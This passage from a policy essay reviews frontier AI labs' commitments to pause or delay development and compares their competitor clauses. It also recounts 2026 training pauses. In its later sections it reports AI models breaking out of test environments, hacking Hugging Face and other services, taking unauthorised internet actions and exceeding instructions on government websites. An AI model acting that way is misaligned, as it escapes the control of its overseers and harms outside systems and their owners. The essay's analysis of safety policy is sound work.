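The last of these reasons is the most convincing. A promise to pause until the safeguards are ready becomes a promise to stop indefinitely if the safeguards can't be built, and Anthropic may not have expected that in 2023. Its main argument about competitors is a weaker reason for rewriting the policy in February 2026, because Anthropic admitted in the new text that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The 2024 footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if that situation arose, so it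 could have kept the promise to pause and used the exception when necessary.

Chris Painter, policy director at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, read an early draft with Anthropic's permission. He told TIME that the change showed Anthropic moving its safety plans into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He took this as more evidence that society was unprepared for the dangers. He liked the new emphasis on publishing information about risk, but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Without the alarm that crossing a threshold would have set off under the old policy, the danger could rise gradually under a more flexible one, with no single moment that forced people to stop and decide.

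*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is more favourable. GovAI argues that a company should be honest about its constraints and not keep a commitment it won't follow. It also fears that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI's defence of the update assumes that Anthropic would have broken the old promise. That may well be true, but it was never tested, because Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to stop a major training run.

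Anthropic handled this change better than it had handled the belief that it would stay behind the frontier. It had warned in 2023 that the policy would evolve, and in 2026 it published the old and new versions, explained the difference and admitted that it was giving something up. Anyone who had joined the company because of the pause promise at least knew that it was gone. That didn't satisfy critics who thought the policy itself had got worse. In November, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the centre had joined a coalition in signing a statement against Anthropic's safety branding. The signatories complained that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first".

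### When version 3 still calls for delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still commits the company to some things whatever other companies do. It must maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections and publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. But the promises to delay development appear in an appendix about competitors and apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

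One promise applies if Anthropic has developed such a model, or will imminently, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The obligation ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.

Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The delay lasts until Anthropic can match or exceed their overall safety, as far as it can judge. If only a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

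None of these promises covers a close race against a competitor that is careless or whose safety Anthropic can't assess. A race does the most damage in that situation, which is also the most likely one because the leading companies are closely matched and know little about each other's unreleased models. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

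Version 3 of Anthropic's policy reversed the default for cases where Anthropic doesn't know enough about its competitors. The 2024 policy required it to pause if its safeguards fell short, unless it found that a competitor had behaved dangerously. Now it may continue unless it has good evidence that its competitors are far behind or behaving well, and in most cases it won't have that evidence.

Anthropic can still choose to pause. It made this explicit in version 3.1, in April 2026, after readers pointed out that the wording was unclear. It now writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing even where the appendix doesn't require it. In his November essay, Amodei went a little further, writing that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. These statements seem sincere, but a company that has promised only to consider pausing can decide not to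 without breaking its promise.

Version 3 also turned the idea behind the 2024 footnote into a procedure. It applies when Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but wants to go ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small. Anthropic must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what good would come of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board, must both approve. This makes it harder for managers to use a competitor as an excuse in private, though the board and the trust are both part of Anthropic's own governance.

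California's law requiring large developers to follow their published safety frameworks may not help much in holding Anthropic to its RSP. Anthropic says in the RSP that it addresses such legal requirements in separate documents, so breaking a promise in the RSP would not necessarily break the law.

### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

The conditions for delay became relevant in practice in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Under the policy, a company meets this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has helped to double the rate of progress, which was the test Anthropic relied on.

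To explain what it means by doubling, Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain. Progress has doubled if a company achieves that 81-fold gain in one year, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the difference and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

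Anthropic had changed this definition more than once. Version 3.0 described a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In version 3.4, released in July 2026, the company said it would not count cases where AI greatly helped its researchers but overall progress stayed level or slowed for other reasons. That is a reasonable way to identify runaway improvement, but it means AI could be doing most of the research without triggering the warning.

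METR had access to unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of two, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

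Anthropic based its November finding on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. It did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. So it is unclear whether Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that is "highly capable" in the policy's sense. Even if it does, the promise that applies when Anthropic is in the lead also requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, and Anthropic has published none. The promise that applies when competitors are careful requires strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk. The appendix therefore does not seem to have forced Anthropic to delay anything.

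Anthropic delayed a training run that month. It also paused general releases, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports, but Amodei presented both steps as voluntary. The filing also shows why a promise tied to the rate of progress may take effect too late. Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and later added that this had already occurred.

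### Competitor clauses at other laboratories

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, also requires some work to wait for safeguards. Under the April 2025 version, a model with a "High" capability, such as giving a novice meaningful help with a known biological threat, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with a "Critical" capability, which could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, needs them during development too.

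The same version introduced a competitor clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

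OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 footnote. Anthropic could invoke the footnote when a competitor was merely on track to pass a threshold, and it did not promise to remain safer than that competitor. But Anthropic did promise to press for regulation, which OpenAI did not. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under its clause, so if it has followed its rule of publicly acknowledging adjustments, it has not used the clause.

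Google DeepMind went further than either of them. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good unless everyone adopts them. It wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Under this wording, Google DeepMind could hold back a safeguard because others had not adopted it. It would not have to find that a competitor had done anything dangerous, remain safer than that competitor, or tell anyone.

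In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk the company could not reduce. A risk counts as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophes. If people could already cause the same catastrophe with a competitor's model, the risk from Meta's model might not count as critical, and Meta could then keep developing it without loosening its promise or announcing a change.

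xAI relied on test scores instead. In its framework of August 2025 it aimed to release models only if they answered fewer than one in twenty of the dangerous requests on its tests. This standard doesn't become easier when a competitor behaves badly, which is an advantage over the other policies. But it is lenient to begin with, since a person with a dangerous request can keep rewording it. It also does nothing to stop xAI from training a more capable model while its safeguards are behind.

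### The Seoul commitments

All five companies had also made the same promise, with no exception for what competitors did. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. They also promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

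The Seoul text lets each company choose its own thresholds, although it asks companies to consider outside views. A company can set a threshold so high that no model will reach it soon, or define it, as Meta did, by what a model adds to existing dangers. The promise not to build a model applies only where safeguards "cannot" keep the risk down, so a company that expects to have sufficient safeguards in a few months can argue that the promise doesn't apply. The commitments are voluntary, and the signatories created no body to decide whether a company had broken them.

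Even so, the competitor clauses are hard to reconcile with the promise the companies signed in Seoul. Suppose OpenAI has set a threshold for intolerable risk and a competitor releases an unsafe model. That release makes the world more dangerous without reducing the risk from OpenAI's own model. If OpenAI then loosens its safeguards and the risk from its model rises above the threshold, it would have to stop to keep its promise. OpenAI could avoid this contradiction only by measuring the risk its model adds rather than the total risk it poses.

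The same difficulty is more obvious in Anthropic's version 3. Anthropic recommends a safety standard for the industry and states that it may continue without meeting that standard. It can reply that its recommendations are not the "thresholds" of the Seoul text, but it would then need to identify some other level of risk at which it would stop regardless of its competitors, and version 3 doesn't give one.

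The most drastic part of the Seoul agreement is the promise not to build certain models, but no company appears to have publicly cited it as the reason for abandoning or withholding one. This is only weak evidence that the promise had no effect, because a company may drop a project early without saying why. The commitments did lead several companies to write safety policies that they might not otherwise have written. xAI, for example, published a draft shortly before the February 2025 deadline.

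### Whether one company's restraint makes a difference

Competitor clauses rest on an argument about marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds. If a competitor has released a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon, a terrorist can use that model. Another company that withholds an equally capable model loses customers without making the terrorist's work any harder.

This argument works best when the competitor has published its model's weights, because people can then copy the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can take it back. It works less well when the competitor sells access through its own servers. That company might fix its safeguards the following week, or governments might make it do so. If OpenAI had loosened its own safeguards in response, its model would then be the only unsafe one left. OpenAI's conditions don't require it to restore its old safeguards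 when the competitor improves.

The argument also holds only if the two models are close substitutes. A second model may be cheaper, better at one crucial step, or available in a country where the first is not. Some attackers will try only the product they already use. So even for misuse, a company has to show that its own model adds little danger, rather than assume so because somebody else's model is dangerous too.

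Marginal risk is a much poorer defence when the danger comes from the model itself. A terrorist needs only one unsafe model, but each additional model that could escape human control adds another chance of catastrophe. As an illustration, suppose four laboratories each have a model with an independent 5% chance of escaping and causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is about 18.5%. If one laboratory holds its model back, the chance falls to about 14.3%. That laboratory has removed more than four of the five percentage points that its own model carried, even though its competitors did nothing.

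This matters especially for version 3, because its promises to delay concern models that can speed up AI research, and one of the main dangers of such models is that they might act against their developers' wishes. A competitor's carelessness doesn't make Anthropic's own model any less likely to do so. To justify continuing, Anthropic has to rely on its other argument, that it would lose research and influence by dropping out. It is hard to measure whether keeping them outweighs the risk from its own models, and Anthropic has an interest in overestimating their value.

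Critics reply that competitor clauses let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. Suppose three companies have safeguards that score ten out of ten, and a fourth releases an equally capable model with safeguards that score four. OpenAI's rule would let the first company drop to five, because it would still be more protective than the fourth. The second would then have two competitors with weak safeguards and a better case for loosening its own, and so would the third after it. If all three did this, each could truthfully say that it added little to the existing risk, but there would be four dangerous models instead of one.

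OpenAI's requirement that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk is supposed to prevent this. It might, if OpenAI also counted the risk from how others would respond, but the clause doesn't require that. The public notice helps somewhat, because other companies and governments would see the first adjustment and could object before the next one. Google DeepMind's wording includes neither the risk requirement nor the public notice.

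Anthropic and its critics both fear that the least careful companies will set the pace. Anthropic expects this to happen if the careful companies stop, while the critics expect it if the careful companies keep going on the same terms. Both outcomes are possible, and which is worse depends on how a careless company reacts when others hold back. If it would race ahead anyway and win the customers a careful company gave up, a pause could leave more people using the less safe model. But if it was hurrying mainly because others were close behind, a pause would give it less reason to hurry.

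An unconditional promise also has a benefit that the marginal-risk argument leaves out. A company that keeps strict safeguards and continues to sell products shows governments and customers that such safeguards are achievable. A careless competitor then can't claim that everybody works as it does. Governments and customers lose that comparison once the careful companies loosen their rules too. This is the race to the top that Amodei describes, and a competitor clause ends it when a competitor behaves badly, which is when it would be most useful.

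Conditional promises could work better if companies had reliable information about each other. Two laboratories that would both rather pause might each continue because neither can verify that the other's safeguards are good enough. In version 3, Anthropic recommends that third parties, ideally under national regulation, decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. For now, each company decides for itself whether its competitors are careful enough that it must keep its promise to pause.

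## Statements by Google DeepMind, Safe Superintelligence and Elon Musk

The leaders of Google DeepMind, Safe Superintelligence and xAI have spoken in favour of slowing down or staying out of the race, but they promised much less than OpenAI or Anthropic. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has talked for years about how he hopes developers will behave when AGI is near. Elon Musk signed a letter asking every lab to pause the same month he set up xAI. Only Safe Superintelligence described in writing what it would do itself, which it called a plan.

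### Hassabis's idea of a pause near AGI

In an interview for *DeepMind: The Podcast*, released in March 2022, the mathematician Hannah Fry asked Hassabis whether DeepMind had a responsibility to pause at any point. "Potentially," he replied. He said he had always imagined that as developers got close to a "gray zone" before AGI, the best thing might be to stop improving the systems and study them in minute detail, perhaps even proving mathematically what they could and couldn't do. He wanted the world's best scientists to help, comparing them to the Avengers superhero team, and said he had already raised the idea with the mathematician Terence Tao.

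This was only a hope, and it was vague because Hassabis didn't explain how anyone would know that the gray zone had begun. But Fry had asked about DeepMind in particular, and Hassabis's answer left open the possibility that DeepMind would stop on its own.

Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, when hardly anybody else was trying to build AGI. They hoped that one careful project could lead for long enough to take its time. They also wanted some protection from the commercial interests of their owner, Google, and negotiated with it for years over a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

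A single careful project can avoid a race only if everyone else is willing to let it win. By then DeepMind had serious competitors, partly because other people did not trust it to be the only leader. In 2017, OpenAI's founders feared that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

### DeepMind after ChatGPT

In September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, DeepMind described a chatbot called Sparrow in a paper but did not release it to the public. In January 2023, with ChatGPT already a success, Hassabis told TIME that he would advocate "not moving fast and breaking things".

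In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team, and put Hassabis in charge. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the merger would significantly accelerate the company's progress in AI. The combined laboratory announced its Gemini models in December 2023 and released major new versions in February and December 2024 and in March and November 2025. Hassabis told the Guardian in August 2025 that, if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab longer while researchers used it for science.

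He seems to have competed willingly, though. In a February 2026 interview with Fortune, he described DeepMind as the "engine room" of Google's products and explained why making Gemini the best of its kind had been an early priority for him. He also argued that Google had to be willing to disrupt its own business, including its search engine, before somebody else did. This attitude is normal for an executive, but people in a race also use the same reasoning to explain why they can't wait.

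At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace than we're currently predicting", so that society could get the transition right. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that Dario Amodei agreed. In another session, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he answered. According to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), which reproduces the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter, he added that "it was always my dream" for developers to collaborate scientifically as AGI approached. He has often suggested an international AI research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

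Chang supplied the condition, and Hassabis agreed that he would argue for a pause if it were met. Some people have described this answer as an offer to pause if everyone else does, but he did not say that Google had agreed to stop, or that he would try to get the other companies to stop. His position had changed since 2022, when he had talked about a pause without making it depend on competitors. The change is understandable, because the leading American companies were only months apart. If Google had paused alone, it would probably have lost its position without giving anybody much more time.

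Hassabis also thought AI might slow down without anyone deciding that it should. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) reports him saying that shortages of parts such as high-bandwidth memory, and a retreat from open research, were limiting how fast the industry could go. These limits might act as natural guardrails. A company can't quietly ignore a memory shortage, as it could a promise. But shortages end when factories make enough parts, whether or not safety research is ready. Secrecy is a doubtful guardrail, since it also makes it harder for laboratories to learn from each other's safety work or to tell whether a competitor is being careful.

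### DeepMind's position in autumn 2026

By the summer, Hassabis was asking governments to act where companies had not. In a June conversation published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories and called for regulation that could keep up with the technology. In July he published an essay with a more specific proposal. Semafor reports that he wanted the United States to set up a standards body and developers to share new models with it 30 days before launch. If the body found major risks, the leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown.

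This is the most practical version of his idea because, under it, somebody other than the laboratories would look for the danger. But the check would come late, after most of the training and perhaps months of internal use. The body could stop a dangerous release but would have little chance to stop the company from building the model. Hassabis's 2022 idea of halting improvements while scientists studied the systems would have applied earlier.

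When Amodei proposed in September that companies slow the growth of capabilities together, Google DeepMind's Hassabis backed the idea "more cautiously" than Sam Altman and Musk did, according to the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, a hostile account of the proposal. Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, told the Financial Times that progress was very fast and that the industry could not allow capabilities to get ahead of safety. He said Amodei's idea was worth considering but that people still had to work out how to implement it, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview.

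In the same interview, Legg disagreed with Greg Brockman of OpenAI that AGI had already arrived. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Brockman had declared that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. Legg thought Astra did not meet even OpenAI's own definition of AGI. DeepMind defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, and Legg still put the chance of a minimal version by 2028 at 50%.

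The disagreement is a serious problem for any plan to slow down near AGI. If Brockman is right, the industry went through Hassabis's gray zone without stopping. If Legg is right, there is an even chance of AGI within about two years, so the gray zone has probably begun or will begin soon. Either way, the industry is at about the point where Hassabis had imagined a pause, but the companies that would have to take part don't agree on where they are, and each could go on believing that the right moment was still ahead or already past.

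DeepMind launched a new institute that week to study the effects of AGI, with Hassabis and Legg among its leaders. In one of its first essays, the DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan criticised how quickly OpenAI had released Astra. Advanced models work through problems partly in words that people can read, which gives researchers a chance to notice bad intentions or mistakes. Shah and Dragan found a worrying decline in how much of Astra's reasoning people could follow. They thought competition might weaken companies' reasons to keep their models' reasoning readable, and that regulation could help.

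They thought the industry could keep building more capable models as long as it designed them to be transparent from the start. The argument is reasonable, although DeepMind also gains when people distrust a competitor's model. James Manyika, a senior Google executive who helps lead the institute, said the only race Google wanted to be in was the race to get the technology right, which any company can say while trying to release the best model.

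### Safe Superintelligence and its plan to avoid the market

When Ilya Sutskever and his two co-founders announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, they planned to escape commercial pressure themselves but did not ask anyone else to slow down. Their "straight-shot" laboratory would go directly to a safe superintelligence without first selling weaker models. A company with no customers has no launch dates to meet or sales to lose, so it has fewer reasons to cut its testing short.

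Safe Superintelligence (SSI) wrote that it planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead", which is not a promise not to race. Taken literally, the statement would require SSI to hold back its models whenever safety fell behind. But "we plan" is weaker than the "we commit" of OpenAI's Charter, and SSI gave no test of whether its safety was ahead. Because SSI keeps its research secret, outsiders would have trouble applying a test even if it had. A laboratory that sells nothing can also still hurry for fear that somebody else will build superintelligence first.

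In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. "Maybe," he said. He still saw the attraction of staying out of the "rat race" of the market, where companies face difficult trade-offs, and of coming out "only when we are ready, and not before". But he said the plan might change, because superintelligence might take a long time and because there was a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world for people to see.

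Patel argued for gradual release, saying that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. He saw no reason why AI should be different. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, so the only question was what SSI would release first. But he also said that over the past year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI incrementally and in advance, and that this might affect SSI's plans.

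His main reason was that somebody has to show people very powerful AI, because almost nobody, including most people who work on AI, can imagine it from reading about it. He predicted that once AI felt powerful, the companies building it would become "much more paranoid" about safety, fierce competitors would collaborate, and governments and the public would want to act. He pointed to a first small step by OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that this was starting. If he is right, a lab that hides its best work may be delaying the point at which everybody becomes more careful.

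These were forecasts about the industry, and events in 2026 partly support them. The heads of rival laboratories began to call for a slower pace as their models became more powerful. But visible progress can also make competitors hurry, as it did when ChatGPT alarmed Google. Sutskever's theory requires fear of the technology to grow faster than fear of losing the race, and he did not explain why it would.

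Sutskever at least discussed his doubts in public before SSI had released anything, so anyone who joined or invested after November 2025 had reason to know that SSI's "straight shot" plan was uncertain. Moskovitz and Gwern had no similar warning that Anthropic might abandon its intention to stay behind the frontier.

### SSI's money and its missing product

SSI has always relied on patient investors for its independence from the market. It raised $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion, and a reported $2 billion more in 2025, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026). Sutskever told Patel that Meta had offered to buy the company while it was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion. He refused, but his co-founder Daniel Gross left to join Meta. Sutskever's refusal is the best evidence that he takes the plan seriously, because a sale would have made him very rich and put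 SSI inside a company that competes for users.

Sutskever also argued that $3 billion went further at SSI than it would elsewhere, because other laboratories spend much of their money on running models for customers, sales staff and product features. He thought SSI had enough computing power to prove its ideas right, though he conceded that more would help a company trying to build the very best system. Patel objected that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that what mattered was how a company used its computing power, and that other laboratories had to divide theirs among many more projects.

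In July 2026 Nvidia announced that it had invested in SSI and would supply the company with Nvidia's newest systems, increasing SSI's computing power tenfold (Nvidia, 2026). SSI wrote that it had "reached the point where our research is worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Neither company disclosed the size of the investment, but it-daily's *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence* cites Reuters and Bloomberg reports of about $5 billion.

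The deal fits SSI's 2024 plan, which included scaling up, and SSI still described itself in the announcement as having one goal and one product. But the deal gives SSI more people to satisfy. Nvidia, the outsider known to have examined SSI's research, invested after getting that rare access, and it makes money when laboratories buy more chips.

In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker of the investment firm Atreides, had said SSI intended to launch its first language model within days. The article lists Nvidia, Alphabet and Sequoia among these investors but gives no source for the claim of pressure, and much of its description of the model is speculation. As of early December, SSI does not appear to have announced a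 model. If it does release one before it has built a superintelligence, it will have given up the straight shot and will have customers and competitors like other labs. It would be harder to say whether it had also given in to commercial pressure, since Sutskever had offered a safety argument for early release months before Nvidia invested.

### Musk, the 2023 letter and xAI

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies didn't agree quickly. Musk was one of the most famous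 signatories.

Musk had incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March, thirteen days before the letter, and was preparing to compete with the companies he was asking to stop. The public learned of the incorporation only in April, when journalists found the filing, so the letter's early readers would have taken him for a worried outsider.

No leading laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter. When Musk introduced xAI in July, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it in a good way. He has also said he knew the letter would be futile but signed it to be on record as recommending a pause.

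Musk's explanation is consistent, since a person can want everybody to stop and still refuse to stop alone, as Hassabis and Amodei do. xAI didn't violate the letter's terms either. It had no model in March 2023, and the first version of its chatbot Grok, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4. The pause would therefore have required nothing of Musk, but it would have held back his competitors for six months while he hired researchers and bought chips. That doesn't prove he signed to gain this advantage, since he had warned about AI for years, but his signature is poor evidence that he was willing to give anything up.

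In Goertzel's harsher account, Musk became alarmed about AI in 2014 and then set out to build AGI himself and "control as much of it as he could". This leaves out his part in founding OpenAI, but it identifies something the letter obscured, which is that Musk has usually seemed more afraid of the wrong people winning the race than of the race itself. In January 2018 he complained that OpenAI was losing to Google, and five years later he presented xAI as a third option to OpenAI and Google. Someone who thinks this way will support a general pause when he is behind and will always have a reason to keep building.

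xAI soon caught up enough for a pause to affect it. In July 2025 it introduced Grok 4 as the most intelligent model in the world. Musk's support for slowing down would therefore have meant more in 2026 than in 2023, but he said less. After Amodei published his proposal on 12 September, Altman agreed that the industry needed "to pace the frontier", and Musk replied, "Dario is right", as Brewster (2026) reports in *'Dario is right'*. Those three words committed xAI to nothing. The 2023 letter had at least named a length of time and the models that a pause would cover.

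## Training pauses and delayed models in 2026

Between April and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic went further than Musk by restricting or delaying several models and pausing parts of their training, usually after one of their own models had done something alarming. Most of these pauses lasted a few weeks, and neither company stopped all its research.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because the model was far better at hacking than earlier ones. The organisations used it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic held back the model's release but not its training, as it had with the first Claude in 2022. OpenAI's known response was to tell investors in a note that it had more computing power than Anthropic.

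The research group Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic could therefore point to a real danger and had enough of a lead to wait.

Ordinary customers got a model of the same class about two months later, on 9 June. Anthropic said at the launch that this model, Claude Fable 5, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which it kept for vetted partners, but that Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, calling the June release "deliberately more conservative".

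### OpenAI's first pause and the delay of Astra

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

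OpenAI publicly disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold then. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did product work, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

On 7 August, OpenAI also said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI slowed Astra's development, as its Preparedness Framework required, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security standards.

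OpenAI's slowdown of Astra training is the clearest case of a lab acting on a published promise to pause, though some training continued under the new standards. The slowdown didn't delay Astra for long, as Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun releasing it as GPT-6 Astra by early September. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that had required the slowdown.

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its monitoring system would need about 20% as much computing power as the models it watched. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is at most about a day of OpenAI's reported spending on experiments in 2025. The estimate excludes engineers' time and delayed research, which probably cost far more.

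Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, said publicly on 14 August that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. It did withhold one model from release that month. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says the company disclosed that it had a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and meant to use it only internally.

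### Anthropic's summer pause

In late July, Anthropic reported that its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

In early September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after these incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of the work had resumed, but some was waiting for manual review or better monitoring tools. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

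If the pause began soon after the incidents, Anthropic had already stopped some training when it said publicly on 14 August that no pause was necessary. That statement is compatible with the pause, since Anthropic stopped only some of its training. But OpenAI may have been pausing at the same time without knowing that Anthropic, its main rival, was too.

OpenAI's leaders were unhappy with this kind of arrangement. Altman wrote on 18 August that the whole field would have to coordinate on shared safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace across laboratories and countries. Without such tools, a company that pauses can't tell whether its rivals are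 keeping similar standards or using the time to overtake it.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, made a similar complaint. He called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. He also thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents, and so had not yet made full use of the time the pauses gave them.

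### OpenAI's second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September an OpenAI research model reached the internet from a test environment that should have kept it offline. Five days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused training, testing and tool use for its latest generation of models. ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer services kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the incident happened and planned to start a new one with more work on alignment.

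Hours before announcing the pause, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

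OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after using teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its defences and fixing those they found. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days, counting from the incident, but training restarted only six days after the announcement.

OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, a rival relying on public statements would have thought OpenAI was still paused. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

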